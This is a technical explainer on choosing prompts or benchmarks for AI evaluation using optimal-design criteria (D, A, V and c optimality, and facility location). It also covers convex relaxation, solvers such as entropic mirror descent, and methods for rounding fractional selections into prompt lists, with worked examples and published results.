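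*Factoring A-Optimality into D-Optimality and Sphericity* (Karl, 2026) gives an exact formula for the disagreement between the D and A criteria. If D is written as det(C⁻¹)^(1/d) and A as d/tr C, so that larger is better for both, then A equals D times a factor between 0 and 1, the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of C divided by their arithmetic mean. Karl calls this factor sphericity because it equals 1 when the evaluator is equally uncertain in every direction. In the example, D is 5.74 for the duplicate and 5.55 for the new ability, a difference of less than 4%. The sphericities are 0.34 and 0.59, so A is 1.94 for the duplicate and 3.27 for the new ability.

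In ordinary experiments, preferring A seems to sacrifice little on D. Karl reanalysed five published pairs of designs for screening experiments, which look for the few factors that matter among many. In two pairs, the designs had equal D values, but the A-optimal design had a lower average variance. The largest difference was in an experiment with 12 runs and 11 coefficients, where the A-optimal design had a 2.6% lower D value and a 12.7% lower average variance.

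*A-optimal Designs under Generalized Linear Models* (2025) reports similar results from simulations with a family of models that includes those for pass-or-fail outcomes. A-optimal designs gave the smallest errors in the estimated parameters and D-optimal designs the largest. Designs that minimised the average prediction variance were only marginally worse than the A-optimal ones. This order is expected because A-optimality targets this kind of error, but the D-optimal design's efficiency was only 57%, which means it would need about 1.75 times as many observations to match the A-optimal design's average variance.

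### The case for D-optimality

A-optimality depends on the units of the abilities, which are largely arbitrary. Suppose the evaluator in the example reports algebra on a scale whose numbers are ten times as large. Every algebra variance grows by a factor of 100, and the traces become 4.03 for the duplicate and 6.43 for the new ability. A-optimality now selects the duplicate, although nothing about the system or the prompts has changed. Stretching the scale by a factor of four would also have changed the selection.

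D-optimality doesn't have this problem. If an invertible matrix M converts the old abilities to new ones, the covariance C becomes MCMᵀ, and its determinant is multiplied by det(M)². This factor is the same for every selection, so their ranking doesn't change. This matters for abilities estimated by a statistical fit, since the fitting software may have set their scale by convention.

Evaluators who prefer A-optimality therefore need to justify their choice of scale. Karl codes the low and high settings of each experimental factor as −1 and 1. The nearest equivalent for AI systems is probably to scale each ability to have a variance of 1 among past systems, so that an error of 1 means one standard deviation among those systems. The scale still depends on which past systems are in the table.

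V- and G-optimality avoid the problem for a different reason. When the units of the abilities change, the prompt vectors change to match, so every predicted score and its variance stay the same. The same is true of c-optimality if the headline score is an average over prompts. Rescaling is therefore a reason to prefer D to A, but not to prefer D to a criterion based on scores.

D-optimality is also easier to optimise with a guarantee. Greedy selection, which adds the best remaining prompt at each step, always achieves at least 63% of the highest attainable information gain. Dereziński and colleagues note that the known guarantees for greedy A- and V-optimal selection generally depend on the problem. In practice the difference may be slight. Smola used a variance criterion to select three benchmarks greedily, and the selections reached at least 97.7% of the optimum on average in each of four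 datasets.

D-optimality is a reasonable default when the evaluator has no particular use in mind and no natural scale for the abilities. But most evaluations have a particular use, and for these V- or c-optimality with a carefully chosen target set seems better.

### Evidence from choosing whole benchmarks

Smola's study, which predicts a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others, also compares the two kinds of criterion on real results. It selects whole benchmarks instead of prompts. Smola collected 11 score matrices from public sources and split the models in each into training and held-out sets in 50 different ways. Each selection method chose benchmarks using the correlations in the training models' scores. Smola then measured R², the share of the variance in the held-out models' other scores that the predictions explained. An R² of 0 means the predictions were no better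 than the training average, and a negative R² means they were worse.

The unknowns here are the benchmark scores. Running some of the benchmarks leaves a residual covariance matrix for the scores of the rest. The selection with the highest entropy minimises the determinant of this matrix, which corresponds to D-optimality, while the selection with the highest "explained variance" minimises its trace, which corresponds to A-optimality. A-optimality and V-optimality coincide here because the quantities to estimate are also the scores to predict.

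A third method, facility location, takes its name from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. It credits each benchmark with its correlation to the most similar selected benchmark, counting negative correlations as zero, and maximises the total:

F(S) = Σⱼ max over i in S of max(Rᵢⱼ, 0),

where Rᵢⱼ is the correlation between benchmarks i and j. Smola took this objective from Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*. It needs only pairwise correlations, and greedy selection has the 63% guarantee for it. If the correlations are squared, the total is never more than the explained variance, since several benchmarks together predict at least as well as the best one alone.

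The table gives the mean R² with five selected benchmarks on Smola's four main matrices. MTEB covers 263 text-embedding models and 56 tasks. The merged matrix combines nine leaderboards and covers 118 models and 114 benchmarks, with 31% of the scores present. BenchPress is the collection mentioned earlier, with two thirds of its scores missing.

| Matrix | Facility location | Explained variance (A) | Entropy (D) | Random |
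|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Merged | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

All the methods used the same splits, so Smola could compare them split by split. Each pair of methods had 32 comparisons, covering the 11 matrices with three, five or ten benchmarks selected. Facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15 and than random selection in 16, and it was never significantly worse than either. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six, by at most 0.005. The matrices overlap and Smola did not correct for multiple comparisons, so these counts overstate the independent evidence. With five benchmarks selected, explained variance had a higher mean than entropy on nine of the 11 matrices. The exceptions were two small matrices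 from the HELM leaderboards.

Smola explains the result with an invented suite of seven benchmarks. Three are nearly identical chemistry tests. Two others correlate weakly with the chemistry tests, a sixth is a slightly noisy average of those two, and the seventh is an outlier that correlates with none of the others. Explained variance and facility location select a chemistry test and then the average, which together cover six of the seven benchmarks. Entropy selects a chemistry test and then the outlier, because the outlier's score is the hardest to predict, even though it provides no information about the other benchmarks.

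D-optimality picks the prompt or benchmark whose score is hardest to predict from the results so far. In the worked example it picked a duplicate, because a prompt with a long vector has a highly variable score, and after one noisy run the second algebra prompt was still harder to predict than the legal one. Here it picks an outlier, because Smola's scores all have variance 1 and a benchmark's score is known exactly once it has been run, which makes the score of a near-duplicate almost perfectly predictable.

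The study measures squared prediction error, which explained variance targets directly, so its results do not show that D-optimality is inferior for evaluators with other goals. They do show that a mismatch between criterion and goal reduces accuracy in practice, and that information measures are not a safe substitute for the real goal. Smola's first version recommended another information measure, mutual information between the selected and unselected scores. Smola withdrew that advice after finding that mutual information's lead over entropy came from a tie in entropy's first step, which rounding errors had decided.

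**Later models.** Evaluators will use a selection on models that did not exist when they chose it. In three datasets, Smola selected five benchmarks using older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. Facility location had the highest R² on two datasets and was close to the best on the third, and it beat entropy on all three (0.718 against 0.581 on one). In a fourth dataset, from the research group Epoch AI, entropy did best at two of four cutoff dates, and the explained-variance criterion did best at the other two. New models there scored far above old ones, so a selection could get a high R² just by reflecting the general improvement. Each of these results comes from a single split by date.

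A criterion can fail when the correlations it relies on are poorly estimated. On BenchPress, no method was significantly better than random selection, which had the highest mean at five and ten benchmarks. The forecast R² for explained variance, which assumed the estimated correlations were correct, was 0.756, but the actual R² was −0.085. On MMLU, the forecast was 0.921 and the result was 0.920. The merged matrix became as unhelpful as BenchPress when Smola trained on only a tenth of its models. Before trusting any criterion, an evaluator can compare its forecast and actual R² on held-out past systems.

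Accounting for the number of questions in each subject also mattered more than the choice of criterion when the budget was small. With 1% of MMLU's questions, facility location reached an R² of 0.836 when each subject's gain was weighed against its number of questions, and 0.373 when the number of questions was ignored. Random selection reached 0.707.

### From benchmarks to prompts

A criterion should score a prompt by how much its answer reveals about the quantities of interest, and an unpredictable answer may reveal little about them. This lesson should carry over because it follows from the mathematics. The need to include everything of interest in the target set should carry over too. When Smola hid a group of related benchmarks from the selection, such as one type of MTEB task, facility location predicted that group no better than random selection did (R² of 0.668 against 0.676). Including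 the group among the targets raised R² to 0.707, even though none of its benchmarks could be selected. An evaluator who cares about safety prompts therefore has to put them in the target set.

The near-tie between facility location and explained variance may not carry over to single prompts. A benchmark score averages many questions and has little noise, so one benchmark can be a good proxy for another, but a single prompt is rarely a good proxy for another prompt. Suppose all prompts have x = 0.5 on one ability with prior variance 1. Each score then has variance 0.25 from the ability plus 1 from noise, and any two scores have a correlation of only 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Facility location would credit an unselected prompt with 0.2 whether the evaluator ran one of the others or 25 of them. Yet running 25 prompts reduces the variance of the ability to 1/(1 + 25 × 0.25), or about 0.14. A-, V- and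 c-optimality count this combined evidence, which is a good reason to prefer them for noisy prompts.

Yao and colleagues tested prompt-level selection on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, with results from 18 frontier models. Their main methods use only text embeddings to select prompts, though they tuned facility location on the results of 12 models and tested it on the other six, rotating which six were held out. They predicted each benchmark score with a plain average over the selected prompts, and measured the relative error of the scores in five areas such as coding and mathematics.

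With 200 prompts, the average error was 11% for facility location and 17% for random selection. Maximising the determinant of the embeddings' covariance, which is similar to D-optimality, gave 16%. With 80 prompts, the determinant rule did worse than random selection (27% against 21%), while facility location had an error of 14%. Selecting the hardest prompts gave errors of nearly 70% at every budget, because every model scores poorly on them.

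The comparison between facility location and the determinant rule is not entirely fair. Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero in their facility-location method, which helps spread the selection over the suite. They suspect that several other determinant rules did badly because those rules selected heavily from one benchmark. A plain average of the scores also puts a rule that favours unusual prompts at a disadvantage, whereas a model of the scores could account for how unusual the prompts are. Facility location still beat random selection when the similarity between benchmarks was not set to zero.

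They also found that prompt descriptions fitted to model results were unreliable with so few models. When they refitted these descriptions on different groups of models, the rank correlation between the resulting similarities was as low as 0.30 on one benchmark. When facility location selected 80 prompts, the error in the overall score was 14% using the fitted descriptions and 5% using text embeddings. Embeddings did much worse when Huang and colleagues used them to predict scores in their failure-rate tests, but here facility location used them only to spread the selection over different kinds of prompt.

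Neither study compared A- or V-optimality with D-optimality on single prompts. Smola found that, at 800 or more questions per model, whole benchmarks chosen by facility location predicted scores better than the same number of questions drawn at random. Smola tested them only against random samples, so the result does not show that whole benchmarks beat well-chosen prompts.

### Picking the best of several configurations

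Sometimes an evaluator wants to make a decision, for example which combination of model, prompting technique and settings to deploy. None of the criteria above fits this goal. Suppose three combinations have estimated pass rates of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.05. A-optimality would value another batch of questions equally for all three, although the third has practically no chance of being the best. The evaluator should concentrate on the first two, but can only know this after seeing some answers, and the criteria above don't take answers into account.

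*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) treats choosing the best configuration as a separate problem from estimating every configuration's score. It uses simple regret, the best configuration's average score minus that of the configuration the evaluator recommends. If the best configuration has a true average score of 0.80 and the evaluator recommends one with 0.78, the simple regret is 0.02, however imprecise the estimates for the other configurations are.

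Their method chooses which configuration to test next and gives it a fresh batch of questions, without selecting particular questions. It calculates a Gittins index for each configuration. Suppose the evaluator could stop testing a configuration and take a sure alternative with score α. The index is the lowest α at which stopping is the better choice, given the cost of further batches and what they might reveal. It is higher for configurations that look good, have uncertain scores or are cheap to test. The evaluator tests the configuration with the highest index, updates its estimate and repeats. Testing stops when the highest index belongs to a configuration that has already answered the whole benchmark. Before then, the evaluator can at any point recommend the configuration with the highest posterior mean minus one standard deviation, which guards against a lucky first batch.

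Xie and colleagues tested the method by replaying stored results for 103 to 1,500 configurations per task. It often reached almost zero regret at 1% to 2% of the cost of testing every configuration, and its stopping rule typically ended testing at 1% to 10%. The better-performing of two versions took its prior from average scores in the same data, but an evaluator with a new task would have to get the prior from related tasks. The proof that the method is optimal assumes that scores follow a Gaussian model, that configurations are independent, and that the evaluator recommends only a configuration that has completed the benchmark. Configurations recommended after 1% or 2% of the cost will often not have completed it, so the evidence for those recommendations is experimental.

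## Solving the problem with fractional selections

Choosing the best k whole prompts is hard in a formal sense. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Subdata Selection*, prove that D-optimal selection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the pool. They expect the same to hold for A-optimality. The usual approach is to solve an easier problem first. The evaluator gives each prompt i a fraction πᵢ between 0 and 1, and the fractions must add up to k. A fraction of 0.3 means counting 30% of the prompt's information, as if the noise in its score had variance 1/0.3 instead of 1. The precision matrix becomes

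M = A + Σ πᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, with the sum running over the whole pool,

and the evaluator looks for the fractions that minimise f(M⁻¹). This easier problem is the relaxation. The evaluator still has to turn the fractions into a list of whole prompts afterwards.

### Why the relaxation is easier

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If no small change to the fractions improves a convex criterion, no large change does either, so a solver can keep making small improvements without getting stuck at fractions that only a larger change would improve.

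In the linear-Gaussian model, M depends only on the fractions, and it does so linearly (with pass-or-fail answers it would also depend on the unknown abilities). It is therefore enough to show that the criteria are convex in M. Start from M and move a distance t in the direction of some symmetric matrix H. Let λⱼ and qⱼ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of M^(−1/2) H M^(−1/2). Then

−log det(M + tH) = −log det M − Σ log(1 + tλⱼ)

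tr (M + tH)⁻¹ = Σ aⱼ/(1 + tλⱼ), where aⱼ = qⱼᵀM⁻¹qⱼ is positive.

As long as M + tH is a valid precision matrix, every 1 + tλⱼ is positive, and both −log(1 + tλ) and 1/(1 + tλ) are convex in t. Sums of convex functions are convex, so the A criterion and the logarithm of the D criterion are convex. The argument for A also works for V and c, with different non-negative aⱼ. E and G are each the maximum of many convex functions, so they are convex too.

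In *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) use the logarithm for the D criterion because, they mistakenly state, the determinant form is not convex. It is convex, since it is the exponential of a convex function, but the logarithm is still easier to work with.

### A bound on every real selection

A real selection is also a fractional one, with k fractions equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The relaxation therefore includes every real selection, and its optimum is at least as good as the best of them. If the summed variance of an evaluator's list is 3% above the relaxed optimum, it is at most 3% above that of the best possible list. This check works for any list, including a random sample or one that an expert chose by hand.

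Yang and colleagues use the bound to grade methods of selecting 1,000 points from a simulated pool of 100,000, with ten features. They measure D-efficiency, which is the d-th root of the ratio of two precision matrices' determinants. Their own selection had an efficiency of at least 99.999%, while random samples averaged 42%. On an A-optimality task in which only five coefficients mattered, random samples averaged 28%. These figures are for a linear model whose vectors are known exactly. With estimated prompt vectors, the bound holds only for the estimates. Yang and colleagues also warn that the bound may be looser for small pools.

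### Testing whether fractions are optimal

A prompt's marginal value is the rate at which the criterion improves as the evaluator increases that prompt's fraction. For D, this is the rate at which log det M rises, and for the other criteria it is the rate at which the variance falls.

| Criterion | Marginal value of a prompt with vector x |
|---|---|
| D | xᵀM⁻¹x |
| A | xᵀM⁻²x |
| Weighted variance tr(BM⁻¹), including V | xᵀM⁻¹BM⁻¹x |
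| c | (cᵀM⁻¹x)² |

For V, B is the average of xxᵀ over the target set. The D value is the variance of the predicted score on the prompt. The c value is the squared covariance between that score and the headline score, so a prompt whose score is uncorrelated with the headline score has a c value of zero, even if its score is hard to predict.

Moving a small amount of selection from one prompt to another improves the criterion if the second has a higher marginal value. At an optimum, no such move can be available. Every prompt that could still go up (a fraction below 1) must therefore have a marginal value no higher than that of any prompt that could go down (a fraction above 0). This implies a common threshold:

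- Fully selected prompts have marginal values at or above the threshold.
- Prompts with fractions strictly between 0 and 1 have marginal values exactly at the threshold.
- Excluded prompts have marginal values at or below the threshold.

Because the criterion is convex, the converse is also true, so any fractions that pass this test are optimal. Yang and colleagues prove the result for a general class of criteria by adapting a 2001 theorem by Sahm and Schwabe.

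The test extends the equivalence theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which assumes no upper limit on the share of observations at one point. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that, without such a limit, xᵀM⁻¹x equals the number of parameters, d, at every point a D-optimal design uses and is no larger anywhere else. The threshold is known in advance because the weighted average of xᵀM⁻¹x is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d. When each prompt can be selected only once, the best prompts reach their limit while their marginal values are still above the threshold, so the evaluator has to find the threshold as part of the solution.

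The marginal values also show how far a set of fractions might be from optimal. By convexity, the possible improvement is at most

(sum of the k largest marginal values) − Σ πᵢ × (marginal value of prompt i).

A solver can stop when this number is small enough, without knowing the optimum.

### The three-prompt example

In the example with two identical algebra prompts, (4, 0), and one legal prompt, (0, 0.9), let s be the total fraction for the algebra prompts and t the fraction for the legal prompt, with s + t = 2. The matrix M has diagonal entries 1 + 16s and 1 + 0.81t.

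For D, the marginal values are equal when 16/(1 + 16s) = 0.81/(1 + 0.81t). Cross-multiplying gives s − t = 15.19/12.96, or about 1.172. Together with s + t = 2, this gives s = 1.586 and t = 0.414. The determinant of M is 26.38 × 1.335 = 35.22, and the marginal value is 0.607 for all three prompts, so the fractions pass the test. The best real selection was the duplicate pair, with a determinant of 33. Its D-efficiency against the bound is √(33/35.22), or 97%, so an evaluator who had not tried the other pairs would know that none could improve on it by more than about 3%.

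For A, equal marginal values would require a fraction above 1 for the legal prompt, so it stops at 1 and the algebra prompts share the remaining 1. The marginal values are 0.81/1.81² = 0.247 for the legal prompt and 16/17² = 0.055 for each algebra prompt. These values satisfy the test with a threshold of 0.055. The summed variance is 0.61, the same as for the real selection of one algebra prompt and the legal prompt. No real selection can beat the relaxed optimum, so the evaluator can prove this one is the best without checking the others.

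Neither solution determines how the algebra prompts share their total. For A, the shares can be 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or anything in between.

### Entropic mirror descent

Allen-Zhu and colleagues recommend a method called entropic mirror descent, which repeatedly multiplies the fractions by factors that favour prompts with high marginal values:

1. Give every prompt the same fraction, k/n.
2. Calculate M, invert it, and compute each prompt's marginal value.
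3. Multiply each fraction by exp(η × marginal value), where η is a step size.
4. Rescale all the fractions so that they add up to k again.
5. If any fraction is above 1, set the largest ones to 1 and rescale the others by a common factor, choosing how many to set to 1 so that the result fits the limits with the least change.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the possible improvement is small.

In the example, all three fractions start at 2/3, and the determinant is 34.39. The marginal values for D are 0.716 for each algebra prompt and 0.526 for the legal one. With η = 1, the factors are 2.05 and 1.69, and the rescaled fractions are 0.708, 0.708 and 0.585. The determinant rises to 34.84. No fraction is above 1, so step 5 changes nothing. If step 4 had given 1.3, 0.5 and 0.2, step 5 would have set the first to 1 and scaled the others up to 0.714 and 0.286. The method ends near 0.793 for each algebra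 prompt and 0.414 for the legal one. The algebra fractions stay equal because the two prompts are identical.

Step 2 takes on the order of nd² operations to build M and compute the marginal values, plus d³ to invert M. The sort in step 5 takes on the order of n log n. For 5,000 prompts and four abilities, nd² is 80,000, so a laptop can do many iterations a second.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that if they average the fractions over all T iterations, the remaining error is at most proportional to √(log n / T). Halving this limit takes four times as many iterations, but the size of the pool hardly matters, since log n less than doubles between 5,000 prompts and 5 million. The constant of proportionality depends on how steeply the criterion can change. Without a prior, it can be very large because M may be nearly impossible to invert. They prevent this by adding a small amount to every fraction,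 which is unnecessary with a prior that covers every ability. In their experiments, they chose step sizes automatically and stopped after 100 iterations for smooth criteria such as A and D, or 1,000 for criteria with kinks such as E. Solving the relaxation still took nearly all of the computing time, with very little spent on turning the fractions into a list.

### Other solvers

When there is no prior and no upper limit on each point's share of the observations, the classical multiplicative update for D-optimality multiplies that share by xᵀM⁻¹x/d. It needs no step size, and the shares always add up to 1. An evaluator who runs each prompt at most once would have to add a step that enforces that limit.

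*On Computationally Tractable Selection of Experiments in Measurement-Constrained Regression Models* (Wang, Yu and Singh, 2016) uses projected gradient descent. Each step adds a multiple of the marginal values to the fractions, subtracts a common amount from all of them, and sets any below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. A simple search finds the common amount that makes the resulting fractions add up to k.

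Wang and colleagues also write the A problem as a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. The program has an extra variable for each ability, which the constraints force to be at least as large as the ability's posterior variance. Interior-point solvers can solve such programs very accurately, so they suit pools of a few hundred prompts. For large pools, Wang and colleagues consider the formulation of theoretical interest only, because it has too many variables.

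The solver of Yang and colleagues uses the optimality test directly. It starts from a real selection and swaps weak selected points for strong excluded ones. It then lets the selected point with the lowest marginal value and the excluded point with the highest become fractional, and finds the best fractions for all the fractional points. It repeats these last two steps until the test is satisfied to within a small tolerance. For the pool of 100,000 points, this took an average of 0.6 seconds on a laptop, compared with 5 seconds for an older first-order method that reached the same D-efficiency. On the A-optimality task, the times were 0.6 and 46 seconds, but the older method was not designed for problems where only some of the parameters matter.

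Some pools are too large to list. A template with 30 yes-or-no features, for example, has over a billion combinations. In *Computing Experiment-Constrained D-Optimal Designs*, Pillai, Ponte and colleagues (2024) solve the relaxation on a short working list, search all the allowed combinations for the one with the highest marginal value, xᵀM⁻¹x, add it to the list and solve again. They repeat this until no combination outside the list has a marginal value above the threshold, which means the solution is optimal for the whole pool. They keep the list short by regularly removing unneeded combinations. The search is itself a hard problem, but they find it manageable when the vector consists of the features themselves. An evaluator could use this method only if the template's features determine the prompt vector, which is a strong assumption for text.

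### How many fractions are necessary

Mirror descent never sets a fraction exactly to 0, so its solution for 5,000 prompts may contain thousands of tiny fractions. Most of them are unnecessary, because an optimal solution exists with at most d(d+1)/2 + 1 fractions strictly between 0 and 1, however large the pool is.

Suppose the evaluator changes only the fractional selections, by amounts δᵢ. The criterion stays the same if M does, which requires Σ δᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ = 0. The sum is a symmetric d-by-d matrix, so this gives d(d+1)/2 equations. Keeping the budget fixed adds one more, Σ δᵢ = 0. If there are more fractional prompts than equations, some nonzero set of changes satisfies all the equations. The evaluator can scale these changes up until a fraction reaches 0 or 1, which leaves M the same and at least one fewer fractional prompt. Repeating this leaves at most d(d+1)/2 + 1 fractional prompts.

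With four abilities, at most 10 + 1 = 11 prompts are fractionally selected. For a budget of 100, at least 90 prompts are therefore fully selected, which leaves at most 10 places undecided. In the three-prompt example, moving selection weight from one algebra prompt to the other changes the D solution from (0.793, 0.793, 0.414) to (1, 0.586, 0.414) without changing the determinant. The same kind of move changes the A solution to (1, 0, 1), which fully selects two prompts and excludes the third.

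Wang and colleagues prove a slightly lower limit, d(d+1)/2, that applies to every optimal solution, not just some. Their proof assumes that the prompt vectors have no special algebraic relationships. A pool of prompts can easily violate this assumption, for example if many prompts have the same pass-or-fail record and therefore the same vector. In simulations with 10 to 100 parameters, the number of fractional points grew only in proportion to d, and they conjecture that this holds generally.

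The limit is useful only when d is small. The covariance method with 65 past systems has d = 65 abilities, so the limit is 2,146 fractional prompts, which is too high to be useful for a budget of 100.

### Unequal costs and quotas

Prompts usually differ in cost. If prompt i costs rᵢ dollars and k is now the total budget in dollars, the constraint becomes Σ rᵢπᵢ ≤ k. An evaluator may also want at least 20 safety prompts or at most 30 coding prompts. For the safety prompts, this means that their fractions must add up to at least 20. These constraints are all linear in the fractions, so the relaxation is still convex, and its optimal value still bounds the value of every real selection that satisfies them.

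With costs, the optimality test uses marginal value per dollar. With quotas, it uses a separate threshold for each category, which is lower where a minimum forces in extra prompts and higher where a maximum keeps prompts out. Each additional constraint raises the limit on fractional prompts by one. For four abilities the limit is 10, so a budget and three quotas raise it to 14.

Pillai and colleagues distinguish limits on the selection as a whole from limits on which experiments are allowed. A limit of the second kind, such as a rule against prompts longer than 2,000 words, only changes the pool. The evaluator can delete those prompts before starting, and every theorem still applies.

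Costs and quotas complicate rounding. The rounding theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues covers a limit on the number of prompts, including when each prompt can be run up to a fixed number of times. It does not cover a budget in dollars or a quota. Its method swaps one prompt for another, which keeps the number of prompts the same but can push the cost over budget or leave too few safety prompts.

*Approximation of a Maximum-Submodular-Coverage problem involving spectral functions* (Sagnol, 2010) gives guarantees for greedy selection, rather than rounding, under a cost budget. For a family of criteria that has D-optimality as a limiting case but excludes A-optimality, an adapted greedy method achieves at least 35% of the best possible value. A slower version that also tries every set of three prompts as a starting point achieves at least 63%, but a pool of 5,000 prompts has about 21 billion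 such sets. The same percentages apply to expected information gain under a prior, because it has the property the proofs need, which is that a prompt adds less when the selection already contains more.

Costs can also make the relaxed bound much looser. Suppose the algebra prompts in the example cost $1 each, the legal prompt costs $0.50, and the budget is $2. The D-optimal fractional selection includes the whole legal prompt and uses the other $1.50 for algebra, giving a determinant of 25 × 1.81 = 45.25. The best affordable real selection is still the duplicate pair, with a determinant of 33, because all three prompts would cost $2.50. Its efficiency relative to the bound is only 85%, even though no better real selection is affordable. The bound should be tighter when each prompt costs a small part of the budget, because less money is left over. With a few expensive agent tasks, a large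 gap may be due only to money that a fractional selection can use but a real one can't.

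## Rounding fractional selections to a list of prompts

The evaluator has a fraction for every prompt and needs a list of k whole prompts. The approximation factor is the ratio of the list's criterion value to the lowest attainable value. For A, a factor of 1.05 means that the summed variance is 5% above the lowest attainable. For D, this section uses the d-th root of det C as the criterion value, so a factor of 1.05 means that the geometric mean of the variances over the d directions is about 5% above the lowest attainable.

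### Taking the largest fractions

The simplest rule is to sort the fractions and keep the k largest. In the D solution of the three-prompt example, the two algebra prompts have fractions of 0.793 each and the legal prompt has 0.414. The rule selects the two algebra prompts, which is the best selection of two whole prompts.

Choosing the prompts with the largest fractions can fail badly when the pool contains many similar prompts, because similar prompts split the weight between them. Suppose four algebra prompts have the vector (2, 0), eight legal prompts have (0, 2), both abilities have prior variance 1, and the budget is four. The relaxation gives half the budget to each ability, and mirror descent splits it equally among identical prompts, so each algebra prompt gets 0.5 and each legal prompt gets 0.25. The rule therefore selects the four algebra prompts, which leaves a summed variance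 of 1.06, compared with 0.22 for two prompts of each kind. The ratio between these variances grows without limit as the vectors get longer, so the rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best selection.

In this case the evaluator can avoid the problem by first shifting weight between identical prompts until two of each kind have a fraction of 1. More generally, the reduction described earlier leaves at most 11 fractional prompts when there are four abilities. There are at most 462 ways to fill the remaining places from those 11, so a computer can try them all, but with many abilities there are too many to try.

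### Flipping coins

Another simple idea is to include each prompt independently, with a probability equal to its fraction. The expected number of prompts is k, but the actual number varies. If 5,000 prompts each have a fraction of 0.02, the list has 100 prompts on average, with a standard deviation of about 10.

Mariet and Sra (2017), in *Elementary Symmetric Polynomials for Optimal Experimental Design*, describe a version that always returns k prompts. It picks an unselected prompt at random, flips a coin weighted by that prompt's fraction to decide whether to add it, and repeats until the list is full. They prove that, with probability 0.8, the result is within a constant factor of the best. They don't specify the constant, and the theorem requires that no prompt vector is too long and that the fractional solution measures all abilities about equally well.

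The coin flips don't account for overlap between prompts. In the example with four algebra and eight legal prompts, this version selects four prompts of the same kind about 5% of the time, leaving one ability untested.

### Proportional volume sampling

Nikolov, Singh and Tantipongpipat (2018), in *Proportional Volume Sampling and Approximation Algorithms for A-Optimal Design*, correct for overlap by drawing whole lists at random, with probability

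Pr(S) ∝ μ(S) × det(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ), with the sum running over the prompts in S.

The weight μ(S) is computed from the fractions and is larger for lists of prompts with high fractions. The determinant is zero for any list that leaves some direction unmeasured, so such lists are never chosen.

The determinant also makes the average easy to calculate. With two abilities and no prior, the summed variance of a list is tr M/det M, where M is the list's information matrix. Multiplying by a probability proportional to det M cancels the denominator, so the average is a ratio of two simple sums. Nikolov and colleagues compare this ratio term by term with the same ratio for the fractional solution. The argument for more abilities is similar.

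When prompts can repeat, they prove a factor for A-optimality of

k/(k − d + 1),

plus an arbitrarily small error. For four abilities and 100 runs, that is 100/97, or about 1.03. The method makes many copies of each prompt in proportion to its fraction and draws k of the copies, so one prompt can appear several times. The guarantee therefore does not apply to an evaluator who runs each prompt at most once. For that case, Nikolov and colleagues prove a factor of 1 + ε once k is at least some constant times d/ε + log(1/ε)/ε². Putting d = 4 and k = 100 into their proof gives a factor of about 1.3.

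Their results do not include a prior, and the sampling is slow. Dereziński and colleagues give its running time as order n⁴dk² log k, or about 10²⁰ operations for 5,000 prompts, four abilities and a budget of 100.

Poinas and Bardenet (2020), in *On proportional volume sampling for experimental design in general spaces*, add a prior and fix the number of runs at k. They show that the average determinant of the posterior covariance is at most kᵈ(k − d)!/k! times the relaxed optimum. This factor is about 1.06 for d = 4 and k = 100. Their method can draw the same point twice, and they found that it gave only modest improvements in practical problems.

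### Determinantal sampling with a prior

A determinantal point process is a random way of picking a subset in which similar items tend not to appear together. Dereziński and colleagues use one that includes the prior precision A:

Pr(S) = [det(A + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ) / det M] × Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ).

The sum and the first product are over the selected prompts, and the second product is over the rest. The probabilities pᵢ are the fractions from the relaxation, and M is the fractional precision matrix. The product of the last two factors is the probability of selecting S when each prompt i is included independently with probability pᵢ. The ratio in front raises or lowers that probability according to how informative S is.

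For A, c, D and V, Dereziński and colleagues prove that the average criterion value of the lists is no worse than the relaxed optimum. Since no real list of k prompts can beat that optimum, the result may look too good. The explanation is that many of the lists have more than k prompts. In the three-prompt example with a budget of two, the formula gives:

| Prompts returned | Probability |
|---|---|
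| All three | 0.44 |
| Both algebra prompts | 0.35 |
| One algebra prompt and the legal prompt | 0.12 |
| One prompt or none | 0.09 |

The sampled list will most likely exceed the budget. Dereziński and colleagues show that sampling it is equivalent to flipping a coin for each prompt and then adding a few more prompts chosen for variety. The added prompts make the lists too long on average.

To control the size, they divide all the fractions by a number slightly above 1, discard any list with more than k prompts, and fill up any shorter list with arbitrary ones. They also draw repeatedly until the criterion value is good enough. The number of prompts they expect to add is at most the effective dimension,

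d_eff = tr(Σ(Σ + A)⁻¹),

where Σ here stands for the information matrix of the fractional solution. If the abilities are independent, each one contributes its information divided by the sum of its information and prior precision. An ability that the prompts measure well contributes almost 1. An ability that the prior already pins down contributes almost 0. In the three-prompt example, algebra contributes 25.38/26.38 = 0.96 and legal knowledge 0.335/1.335 = 0.25, so d_eff is 1.21.

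If k is at least 4d_eff, the method finds a list of k distinct prompts with a factor of at most

1 + 8d_eff/k + 8√(ln(k/d_eff)/k).

With d_eff = 4 and k = 100, the guaranteed factor is 2.76. A stronger prior that reduced d_eff to 1 would raise it to 2.80, because the square root dominates at this budget and becomes slightly larger. Guaranteeing a factor of 1.1 would take over 60,000 prompts.

Effective dimension is more useful when there are many abilities. The covariance method with 65 past systems has d = 65. Suppose the fractional solution provides 50 times the prior precision in three directions and 0.05 times in the other 62. Then d_eff is 5.9, and the guaranteed factor for 100 prompts is 2.82, about the same as for four abilities.

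Dereziński and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with budgets between d and 5d. Even with equal fractions for every point, it gave lower summed variances than uniform sampling. With fractions from the relaxation, it matched or slightly beat greedy selection at a similar running time.

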